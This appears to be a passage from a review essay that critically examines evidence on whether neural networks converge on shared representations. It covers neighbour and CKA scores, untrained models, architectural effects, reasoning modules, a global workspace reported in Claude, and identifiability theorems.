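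On the same 204 combinations, this score was above chance every time and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods to the global structure, but their tree is a doubtful measure of global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to attach it. One link can join at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so more than half of the tree's links are between nearest neighbours. For example, networks 3 and 4 in the earlier table of eight inputs have a CKA of practically 0, but their trees share the four links within close pairs, out of seven links in total. Across the 204 combinations, the tree score and the neighbour score have a rank correlation of 0.968, as one would expect if both measured mostly local agreement.

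You and colleagues' results on distances are more informative. They kept the shared links but gave each one a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well the two networks agreed on its length:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the lengths of the link in the two networks, after correcting for overall scale, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

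| Tolerance τ | Share of the neighbour score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance will lower the scores, so the decline in the table is not by itself evidence against convergence. But You and colleagues found that the scores also rose less with model size as the tolerance became stricter. If larger networks were converging on the same distances, that rise should have persisted. This finding agrees with Gröger and colleagues' result for short distances.

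### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation based on a model in which every object has a small number of attributes, such as "red", "animal" or "outdoors". A network has a direction for each attribute, and represents an object as the sum of the directions for its attributes, each multiplied by a strength, plus some noise. An object's attributes are the same for all networks, but the directions, strengths and noise depend on the network and its training. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when the directions interfere little and the noise is small, two objects are close together in any such network if they share enough attributes. The exact distances can still differ, because one network may give "red" twice the strength that another does.

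Bangachev and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to split a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They extracted features from 30 representations of the same captioned photographs. Neighbour scores based on these features were usually higher than scores based on the original activations, especially between images and text, as the model predicts if the features correspond to shared attributes. The exceptions were mainly pairs from the same modality, which they attribute to the similar training of such networks. Subtracting each network's average representation also raised agreement for every pair.

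These results fit the model but don't establish it. Sparse autoencoders have known faults, such as features that mix several attributes, and a cleaner signal could raise the agreement for other reasons. All the networks had at most 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while the largest current language models have more than a trillion.

### From a thousand inputs to millions

In a collection of about 1,000 inputs, an image's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car may have other vehicles as neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the original 1,024 images and captions as starting points but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. In a collection of millions, a vision model might find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model might find captions that name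 the same make of car.

One test compared the vision model DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million images and captions. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size. The larger collection lowers the chance level to less than one in a million for ten neighbours, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the score expected from unrelated networks. But on average, an image and its caption have less than a tenth of one neighbour in common out of ten.

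Scores might have dropped partly because matching ten neighbours among millions is difficult. Koepke and colleagues checked this by comparing models of the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP. These pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so agreement nearly disappears only when images are compared with text. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the agreement between images and text stayed the same at every collection size.

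The trend with ability also depends on neighbourhood size. Among a million inputs, better language models still agreed more with DINOv2 on the nearest 1%, but no longer on the ten nearest neighbours. The agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was on the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs, which is local compared with CKA but still coarse. They did not test finer neighbourhoods, so the two experiments do not conflict.

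Koepke and colleagues also evaluated 55 language models and tested whether the line fitted to the original ones predicted how well the newer ones agree with DINOv2. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. R² was 0.49 when ability was measured by text prediction and 0.30 when it was measured by common sense, so the old trend partly held. With tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, as the newer models agreed with DINOv2 less than the line predicted. Agreement with DINOv2 seems to level off, but the test doesn't show whether better vision models would raise it further, because the only other vision models checked were other sizes of DINOv2.

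In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues dropped the assumption that each image has exactly one caption. They used one collection with eleven generated captions per image and another with twelve generated images per caption. The neighbour scores fell as they added alternatives, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. They treat this more as a fault of the score than as evidence against convergence. With twelve images per caption, an image's nearest neighbour is often another image made from the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to be a caption for something else.

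### Missing detail or different organisation?

Short captions could explain much of the disagreement between image and text networks, since a network cannot represent details that its input leaves out. In 2024, Huh and colleagues expected agreement to be limited by the information that images and captions share, but left open whether the limit would matter in practice. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of caption length by generating captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet images. Agreement rose with longer captions at first, but stopped rising between 100 and 250 words.

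The remaining gap between vision and language models depends on the measure. Their agreement was 83–92% of the agreement among vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% on a rank correlation of all pairwise distances, which gives more weight to small differences. The rank correlation between vision and language was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions of variation in each network, but 0.55 when they kept all directions, so the networks agree best on a few broad distinctions.

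Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but organise the details within each category differently. Their separate figures for agreement within and between categories support the second claim less clearly. Within categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement among vision models. Between categories, the rank correlation was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By these figures, the disagreement is about as large between categories as within them. The levelling-off suggests that missing detail is only part of the cause, but even a long caption leaves out much of the image, so missing information may still explain some of the remaining gap.

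Huh and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Huh and colleagues never claimed that present networks agree fully, and Koepke and colleagues do find shared coarse structure. They differ on whether that structure is an early stage of full convergence. So far, the results for fine neighbourhoods and exact distances give little sign that it is.

### Independence of the sample, and the problem of shared web data

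Networks trained on different large collections of human images and texts tend to agree on which broad groups of things belong together. The surviving evidence is therefore compatible with independence of the sample, but only for coarse structure. None of these experiments tests independence of any data, because all the networks learned from records of the same human world. The PMI argument gives a rule for checking independence in form, but only the study of colours compares a network's similarities with the co-occurrences in its data.

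A result on word frequency gives some support to the idea that representations do not depend on the particular sample of training data. Bangachev and colleagues sorted common English words by frequency and measured how well different language models agreed on the neighbours of each group of 500 words. The models agreed more on frequent words. Agreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*f*, where *f* is word frequency, which is how the error of an average normally depends on the number of observations. The pattern remained when they used only words of one grammatical class, or only words that every model processes as a single token. This is what we would expect if any large sample of text led to nearly the same representation of a common word, while the representation of a rare word depended on the few passages containing it in that model's training data. However, the frequencies came from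 a general word list rather than from each model's training texts.

The larger problem is that the training data overlap. Developers of language models collect much of their text from the same websites, so the models' training samples are not separate. Wikipedia, the source of the original test captions, is a standard part of these collections. Two models trained on the same pages may agree because of something peculiar to those pages, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from agreement due to structure they would have learned from any pages.

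Comparing images with text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, sort both into the same categories, and publish images next to the words that describe them. Koepke and colleagues write that broad agreement on categories is "expected from overlapping internet data". The networks also have similar designs. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that run well on existing hardware, and both habits could make networks alike. Some similarity scores are high even for untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones.

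More models of the same kind would therefore add little evidence. A stronger test would keep the architecture fixed and train networks on sources with no documents, authors or subjects in common, then measure how much the networks' agreement falls as the sources become more different.

### Agreement between networks and agreement with reality

Even if networks agreed perfectly, the second half of the hypothesis would remain open. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts both the observed convergence and the mathematics but argues that neither supports the comparison with Plato. The scores compare relations among inputs, and the proposed end point is a statistic of how often observations occur together in the data, so neither refers to an ideal object behind the data.

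The paper proposes an alternative reading based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this reading, human categories are useful groupings whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways without sharing a single essence. Images and words fit together because people use both in the same activities, within limits set by the physical world. Networks trained on them then converge on the way people use images and words at a particular time, which will change as people's habits do. For example, although the sun sets just as often in other places, a network trained on holiday photographs may place beaches close to sunsets because people like to photograph beaches at sunset. A network trained on travel writing could place them close together for the same reason.

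Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a modest and an ambitious reading of the hypothesis. The modest reading is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. The ambitious reading is that they increasingly recover the structure of reality itself, as some philosophers believe successful scientific theories do. Landau and Keren object that similarity scores cannot support the ambitious reading because they do not determine what a network's states represent. Suppose a state activates for dogs and also, in poor light, for horses. It could represent dogs and sometimes activate in error, or it could represent anything that looks like a dog in that light. Two networks with this pattern would score as perfectly similar under either interpretation. The evidence is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that networks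 trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures.

These objections are weaker against the modest reading, which Huh and colleagues partly allow for. They note that one can treat the joint distribution of observations as the "Platonic reality", with no world state behind it. But this makes the claim less surprising, since two good statistical models of the same distribution should agree on it. Networks also always learn from recorded observations, whose distribution depends on who recorded them and why.

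The study of colours is the most direct comparison between networks and something outside their training data. Language models trained only on text arranged colours much as people see them, so they agree with human perception as well as with other networks. But CIELAB, the colour space used for the comparison, describes human vision, which relies on three types of colour receptor, while many birds have four. The match therefore shows that the models recovered something about the people who wrote the texts, but not how much they recovered about light.

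## Which features of a network's organisation come from its architecture?

Networks that agree on broad categories have usually learned from overlapping data, but most also have similar architectures, which could explain part of their agreement. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) go further in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, proposing to characterise a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule rather than by its trained weights.

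### Describing a network by its code

Lillicrap and Kording point out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights, which contain its knowledge of many kinds of object. People can only understand a description that is short enough to take in. The code is short enough, but the weights would first have to be compressed. Engineers do compress networks, for example by deleting weights that hardly affect the output, but the result is still far too long to read. Deleting nine in ten of 60 million weights would still leave 6 million. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn are likewise far simpler than the connections that result.

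The code alone doesn't determine the trained network, because the same 100 lines can produce a network that recognises birds or one that recognises tumours, depending on the data. A complete recipe must therefore include the data, which makes it long. A million photographs of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes, far more than the 0.24 gigabytes taken up by 60 million weights of 4 bytes each. A short description such as "a million pictures of everyday objects" can replace the photographs only when explaining organisation that doesn't depend on which pictures were used. How much a short recipe explains therefore depends on how much of the organisation is independent of the sample, which is still in dispute.

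Even where the short recipe is enough to reproduce a network's organisation, it doesn't describe that organisation. The learning rule moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error, but one has to train the network and look inside to find out which features form. A useful summary can also cover just part of a network. For example, a neuron that receives an 11 × 11 patch of pixels in three colours has 363 weights, and "responds to vertical edges" summarises them in four words, with some loss of accuracy. Lillicrap and Kording may be right that most of a large network has no such summary, but one can't show this from the number of weights.

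### What untrained networks already show

Examining an untrained network, whose weights are still random, can show more directly what the architecture contributes. Any structure found in that network does not require training.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that researchers then try to interpret. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and scored the features automatically. In such scoring, a language model typically reads passages where a feature is active, describes what they have in common, and uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Features from random transformers often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

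An untrained language model assigns each token a random list of numbers. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles (the typical cosine between them is about 0.016), so each token has a nearly separate direction. The random layers preserve some of this separation, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever the word "whale" appears. Although the network has learned nothing about whales, the description "the word whale" predicts very well when the feature is active.

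A high interpretability score doesn't show that training produced a feature, but trained and untrained networks can still differ in their features. For instance, there is no reason to expect an untrained network to place "whale" near "dolphin", and a small experiment with four language models supports this. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested whether related concepts with different wording lie closer together than chance would predict. In trained versions of Qwen2 and Mistral, they did at all five layers tested. In untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, none of 20 tests found such an effect.

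Untrained networks also do not isolate the effect of architecture, because their activations depend on how the random weights were drawn and on the test inputs. For example, if two random networks roughly preserve the distances between their inputs, both will give similar representations to photographs with similar pixels. The two networks' representations will then match because their architectures preserve similarities already present in the photographs.

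### Are untrained language models more alike than trained ones?

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports that untrained language models are more alike internally than trained ones, with an average CKA (a measure of similarity between representations) of 0.864 against 0.612. The study recorded the activations of 14 language models at the last token of each of 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The paper concludes that much of the convergence between language models comes from their architecture, and that learning makes them less alike.

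Both figures could be inflated, because with 800 inputs and 4,000 neurons the chance level of CKA for isotropic noise is 4,000/4,800, or about 0.83. Chance could explain a large part of the 0.864 score, but not all of it, because that would require about 5,100 equally strong directions and most of these models have narrower layers. Training can also lower the chance level by concentrating the variance in fewer directions. With 50 effective dimensions, the chance level would be about 0.06, so CKA could fall during training even if the networks' real similarity stayed the same.

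The neighbour score is a useful check on CKA because its chance level is only about 0.006 for five neighbours among 800 problems, whatever the width. The untrained models scored 0.592 and the trained ones 0.435, so inflated CKA doesn't explain why the untrained models were more alike in this study. Cárdenas Piepereit made the same comparison for one pair of models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and the two scores disagreed.

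| | Score | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convergence Without Understanding*, 14 models | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| | Neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, one pair | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| | Neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

The CKA figures for this pair are almost uninformative, because two unrelated networks could have produced both. The test used 24 pairs of concepts, or at most 48 inputs, in layers of roughly 800 neurons, so isotropic noise could give a CKA as high as 800/848, or 0.94. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA after training to a few activation dimensions with very large values. If a single dimension dominated each network, the chance level would be 1/49, or 0.02.

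The neighbour scores of the two studies still conflict, probably because the studies used different kinds of input. An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, so its activation at the last token is roughly an average over all the words. Two long problems with many words in common will therefore be neighbours in nearly any untrained transformer. Short concepts with no words in common lack this overlap, so their neighbours will differ from one untrained network to another. If this is right, much of the similarity that *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes to architecture comes from the wording of the inputs, which the architecture preserves.

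One of the paper's findings about trained models fits this explanation. Their CKA was higher on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830), and their neighbour scores were also higher on the harder problems. In the six models tested, attention was more evenly spread on the harder problems too. The paper suggests that evenly spread attention makes the models alike, because each then averages over the text instead of selecting the parts that its own training has made important. This evidence is only a correlation, and mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

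It is also unclear in which layers training reduces similarity. The paper reports a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, which is higher than the untrained average. It also splits each network at the first layer whose activations can be used to predict whether the answer will be correct. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The trained models therefore differ mainly in their later layers, where they prepare an answer.

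Another control in the paper seems to have failed. CKA between the models' embedding layers, which turn each token into numbers before any other processing, was 0.000. The paper presents this as evidence that similar vocabularies do not cause the convergence. But with 800 inputs, even unrelated networks would average at least 0.001 if their activations varied at all. More likely, every prompt ended with the same token, so each model's embedding layer had the same activation for every problem and there was no variation to compare.

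Even a flawless comparison would not show how much of the trained models' similarity comes from architecture, because training could replace the networks' initial similarity with learned similarity. The score of 0.435 would then be entirely due to learning, although it is lower than 0.592. Comparing each trained network with its own untrained version would help show how much of the original geometry is left.

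### Does the type of architecture predict similarity?

Another approach is to compare trained networks of different types. Three of the models Cárdenas Piepereit compared (Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral) are causal, which means each token can draw only on the tokens before it. FLAN-T5 has an encoder in which each token can draw on the whole text. In the middle layers, similarity measured by CKA was between 0.16 and 0.42 for pairs of causal models, and between 0.013 and 0.11 for pairs that included FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that by this measure the type of architecture predicts similarity better than the model's developer or the source of its data.

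The neighbour scores do not support this. They ranged from 0.19 to 0.43 among the causal models and from 0.10 to 0.40 between those models and FLAN-T5, so the two ranges largely overlap. Much of the apparent separation in CKA may come from the few dimensions with very large activations, which distort that measure.

The choice of models is a bigger problem. Alibaba, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Google each trained one of the four, so the study cannot show whether models from the same company would have been more alike. FLAN-T5 is the only model with an encoder, but it also differs from the others in its objective and training data.

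FLAN-T5 did differ from the causal models in another test. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate one model's activations into another's, then checked which of 20 questions in the second model had activations closest to each translation. The closest was the correct question 45–50% of the time between causal models, but 5% of the time, the chance level, from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. Again, the difference could be due to the architecture, the objective or the data.

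### Operations that work on any content

Architecture could also matter by affecting which kinds of computation a network can perform. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes computations by why they give good results. A content-specific computation works only because of what its particular input and output represent. For example, an image network may map certain patterns to "train". This mapping is right because those patterns tend to come from pictures of trains, and it doesn't help with recognising cherries. A non-content-specific computation works in the same way whatever its inputs represent. From "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", one can infer that Abe flies, and the same rule applies to premises about meerkats.

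Shea's main example is the differentiable neural computer, a network that can store records of past situations in a separate memory. Given a new situation, the network calculates how similar that situation is to each record. It uses the same calculation for every record, so it doesn't have to learn a new one for each.

Without such an operation, a network may need separate machinery for each combination of inputs, and 1,000 possible words make a billion possible three-word sequences. A network can learn to treat similar sequences alike, which reduces the machinery it needs, and Shea grants that networks without an explicit memory have done better than critics expected. But the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

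Attention, the operation by which transformers move information between tokens, shows how an architecture can supply a non-content-specific computation. For each token *i*, the network computes a query *q*ᵢ, which determines what the token looks for. For each token *j* that it can draw on, it computes a key *k*ⱼ, which determines what the token can be found by, and a value *v*ⱼ, which is the information to pass on. Leaving out a constant that scales the inner products, the output for token *i* is

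outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

Suppose two earlier tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 7 and 3, and the query is (4, 0). The inner products are 4 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the output is 6.93, nearly a copy of the first value. If that value were −2 instead, the output would be −1.91. The operation retrieves whatever value belongs to the best-matching key, even if that value never occurred in training.

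Shea applies the distinction to whole patterns of activation, which carry the content, and not to single neurons. Otherwise every neural network would count as applying uniform rules, since each neuron multiplies and adds in the same way. Attention does count, because it compares one pattern with another, much as the differentiable neural computer compares a situation with its records.

How a network uses attention depends on training, however, because learned weights produce the queries, keys and values. One part of a network might learn to find the object of any sentence, which is fairly general, while another might learn only to connect "Paris" with "France". Shea cites evidence that some components of transformers specialise in relatively general operations, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing, but thinks that learned steps between layers are often content-specific. Similarly,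 a convolutional architecture applies the same weights across the whole picture, but training determines which patterns of edges those weights turn into which shapes.

Every transformer can retrieve by matching before training, so this ability does not depend on data. With random weights, the retrieval is little more than averaging, and what a trained transformer retrieves depends on what it has learned.

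### Modules for kinds of reasoning

Some organisation appears only after training yet recurs in many models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They looked for separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), social reasoning and physical reasoning, which rely on largely separate brain networks in people.

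Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "The keys on the table ..." and "The key on the table ...". For each neuron, they estimated

importance = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.4, the neuron's importance is 0.6. A neuron scores high only if it both responds to the difference between the problems and affects the answer.

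Han and colleagues then listed the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap of two lists by dividing the number of neurons on both by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for two tasks of different kinds. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four kinds of task.

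To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers replaced the activations of one task's most important neurons while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average if the tasks were of the same kind and by 2.5 points if they were not. Language was the most separate, as replacing its neurons' activations lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks of other kinds. The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

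These effects are so large partly because the replacement activations came from the alternative problem, which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Han and colleagues also replaced activations with their averages. For formal reasoning, accuracy then fell by 8.0 points on tasks of the same kind and 0.6 points on others. For physical reasoning, it fell by only 1.8 and 0.6 points respectively.

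The modules are also less separate than the name suggests. In a model with 2 million neurons, each list has 2,000, and two random lists would share about two. The lists for tasks of different kinds overlap by 3.0%, which means they share about 117 neurons, far more than chance would predict. When the lists included the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within kinds and 10.2% between them. Specialisation is therefore strongest among a small number of neurons, and different kinds of reasoning share most of the network.

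Some of the overlap within kinds may come from the tasks' format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, and several arithmetic tasks differ only in whether the numbers appear as digits or words. Han and colleagues used four measures of prompt similarity to check whether similar wording could explain the grouping. The measures reproduced the grouping less well than the neurons did, and the effect of kind remained after adjusting for each one. But adjusting for the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences left an effect less than half as large as adjusting for any of the others did.

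Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an older transformer with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 could do the language tasks but almost none of the others. It showed a separation between language and the other tasks, but no clear separation among the kinds of reasoning. A transformer architecture is therefore not enough to produce the modules, and the same prompts don't produce them in every model. GPT-2 is far smaller than the other models and learned from less text, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

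### A global workspace

Global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in neuroscience, holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic and local, while a small part becomes widely available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in Claude, Anthropic's language model.

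The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a method for finding representations that the model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each activation changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the J-lens averages, over many contexts, the effect of activations on later outputs. Suppose strengthening one direction raises the score of the word "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three contexts. The average effect is 2, so the direction counts as linked to "spider". A direction that raises the score by 6 in one context and lowers it by 6 in another has an average effect of zero. The method therefore favours representations that affect the model's output similarly across contexts.

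Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, describe the J-space in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* as lying in a band of intermediate layers. The claim that it works like a workspace is about its function, so one can accept it without believing that Claude is conscious.

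Part of this result could follow from the architecture. Any transformer has a Jacobian, even with random weights, so some directions will affect the later words more than others. Each layer also adds its result to a running total that passes through the whole network, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. This gives every transformer a shared channel, which a workspace needs. But a shared channel doesn't explain why its directions should correspond to concepts, or why the model should use them for reasoning. Applying the J-lens to an untrained copy of the same model would separate the effects of the architecture from those of training.

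The evidence that the workspace exists in other models is also weak. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that the method works on another model but not that this model has the same overall organisation.

### What recurrence across models can show

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity "may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems", because it appears in both brains and language models. They argue that a system that does several kinds of reasoning at once needs to keep them from interfering with each other. Improving at arithmetic during training could also damage social reasoning if both used the same neurons. Separate neurons would help with both problems, and this explanation would apply to any learner with similarly varied tasks.

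The six models are poor evidence for such a general claim because they have so much in common. All are transformers that learned to predict the next token of large collections of human text, and all had further training to follow instructions. Agreement among them could come from any of these. Brains have a different architecture and learning rule, which makes the models' resemblance to them more interesting, but the models learned from text written by people, and the resemblance could come from that text. A physics textbook and a novel about a marriage call for different kinds of reasoning, but they also differ in vocabulary and style. A network that learned to separate kinds of text could therefore acquire separate neurons for kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues controlled for the wording of their test prompts, but not for how the training text was divided into these kinds.

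Adding more models does not remove this problem. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, reports a layered arrangement in 30 models from eleven families. Neurons for particular languages are mostly in the first and last layers, neurons for abstract patterns such as "tipping point" are in the middle, and neurons for topics are between these two groups. The task requires some of this arrangement, since a language model has to read and produce words of a particular language. The arrangement appears only in the first layers of the Gemma 4 models, which also process images and sound, and Nordfors suspects that mixing several kinds of input is the cause. If so, the arrangement depends on the data. But Nordfors does not describe how the neurons were mapped, so the result needs independent confirmation.

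Better evidence would come from changing one shared factor at a time:

| Change | If the modules remain | If they disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Same text and objective, but a network without attention | They do not require attention | Attention contributes to them |
| Same architecture and sentences, but every document mixes all four kinds of reasoning | They do not require separate kinds of document | The way people divide up their writing contributes to them |
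| Same architecture, but training on data that people did not produce | They do not require human text | They require something that human text provides |

A network with random weights would be less useful for this purpose because it cannot solve the tasks, so it has no mechanisms for solving them that could be separate or shared. The same problem arises whenever a change leaves a network unable to reason, because we can't tell whether it lacks the modules or the ability. The networks in each comparison should therefore be about equally good at the tasks. This makes the experiments expensive, since GPT-2 is too small to do most of the tasks.

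## How far does the training data determine the organisation?

The way people divide up their writing might explain why language models develop separate modules. A broader position is that the statistics of the training data determine a network's organisation, whatever route training takes, so one could derive the organisation before training begins. The argument starts from the best possible solution to the training objective, which for a language model is the true probability of every next token in every context. These probabilities depend only on the source of the text. If training brings every large network close to this solution, these networks will all have nearly the same outputs. The remaining step is to show that networks with the same outputs also have the same representations.

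### Networks with identical outputs

This doesn't hold for hidden layers in general. The two small networks that returned the larger of two numbers had identical outputs but different hidden neurons. For the last hidden layer, however, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that identical outputs do imply the same representation, up to a linear map. Their theorem covers networks that turn an input *x* into a list of *M* numbers, f(x), and have another list of *M* numbers, g(y), for every possible answer *y*. The probability of an answer is

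p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In a language model, *x* is the text so far, f(x) is the last hidden layer's representation of it, and g(y) contains the output weights for token *y*. GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers have this form.

Dividing the probabilities of two answers A and B removes the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

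log [p(A | x) / p(B | x)] = f(x) · (g(A) − g(B))

Suppose *M* is 1 and two networks give identical probabilities. If g(A) − g(B) is 2 in the first network and 0.5 in the second, a log ratio of 3 requires f(x) to be 1.5 in the first and 6 in the second. The same reasoning applies to every input, so the second network's representation is always four times the first's.

With *M* dimensions, one needs *M* such equations. The diversity condition requires *M* pairs of answers whose differences g(A) − g(B) are linearly independent in both networks. Writing these differences as the columns of a matrix L for the first network and L′ for the second gives

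L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), and therefore f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x)

The matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every input. The starting weights and the order of the data can therefore affect the last hidden layer only through this one linear map.

The diversity condition requires at least M + 1 possible answers, where M is the number of dimensions in the model's representation. Language models usually meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. An image classifier with ten categories and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer does not meet it.

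Even where the theorem applies, two equivalent networks can have low neighbour scores, because a linear map may stretch some directions more than others. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) also points out that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true variables behind the data.

The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last hidden layers were much closer to linear maps of one another than three earlier layers were. In a separate experiment with image networks, linear similarity rose with the amount of training data and the number of hidden units.

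### Networks with nearly identical outputs

Two trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that near agreement is not enough. For example, two networks could assign these probabilities to a photograph of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
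| Network 2 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, is 0 for identical distributions and only 0.0018 here. But the log ratio of the probability of "dog" to that of "truck" is 2.2 in the first network and −2.2 in the second. The proof for identical outputs relies on these ratios, so when they differ, the representations can differ too, even though the training objective barely changes.

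Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks that exploit this. They rearranged the answers' output weights, moved the inputs' representations to match, and then steadily increased both networks' confidence. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001. So when every training input has a single correct label, two networks can fit the data almost perfectly with unrelated representations.

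A milder case also occurs in trained networks. Two classifiers of small photographs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. This example is less worrying than the theorem because each network had to fit ten categories into two dimensions, and because their outputs were far from identical, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

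A stricter measure of agreement does limit how different the representations can be. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that compares log probabilities, so that unlikely answers also count. If two networks are within ε of each other by this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. A dissimilarity of 1 means that the representations have nothing in common, so the bound is only useful when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions, but about 0.0001 for the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model. Even the two-dimensional photograph classifiers were about 1.55 apart, which is too far for the bound to be useful.

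Real networks may still be more alike than the guarantee requires. On an artificial classification task, Nielsen and colleagues trained twenty networks at each of several widths and found that wider ones had more similar outputs and representations. The task was the same at every width, so the data alone can't explain the difference, and some inductive bias of wide networks must contribute. Natural text may also constrain a network more than labelled photographs do, because a phrase like "She opened the" has many plausible continuations and training determines their relative probabilities fairly well, although some phrases, such as "the United States of", have almost only one.

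### Predicting a hidden process

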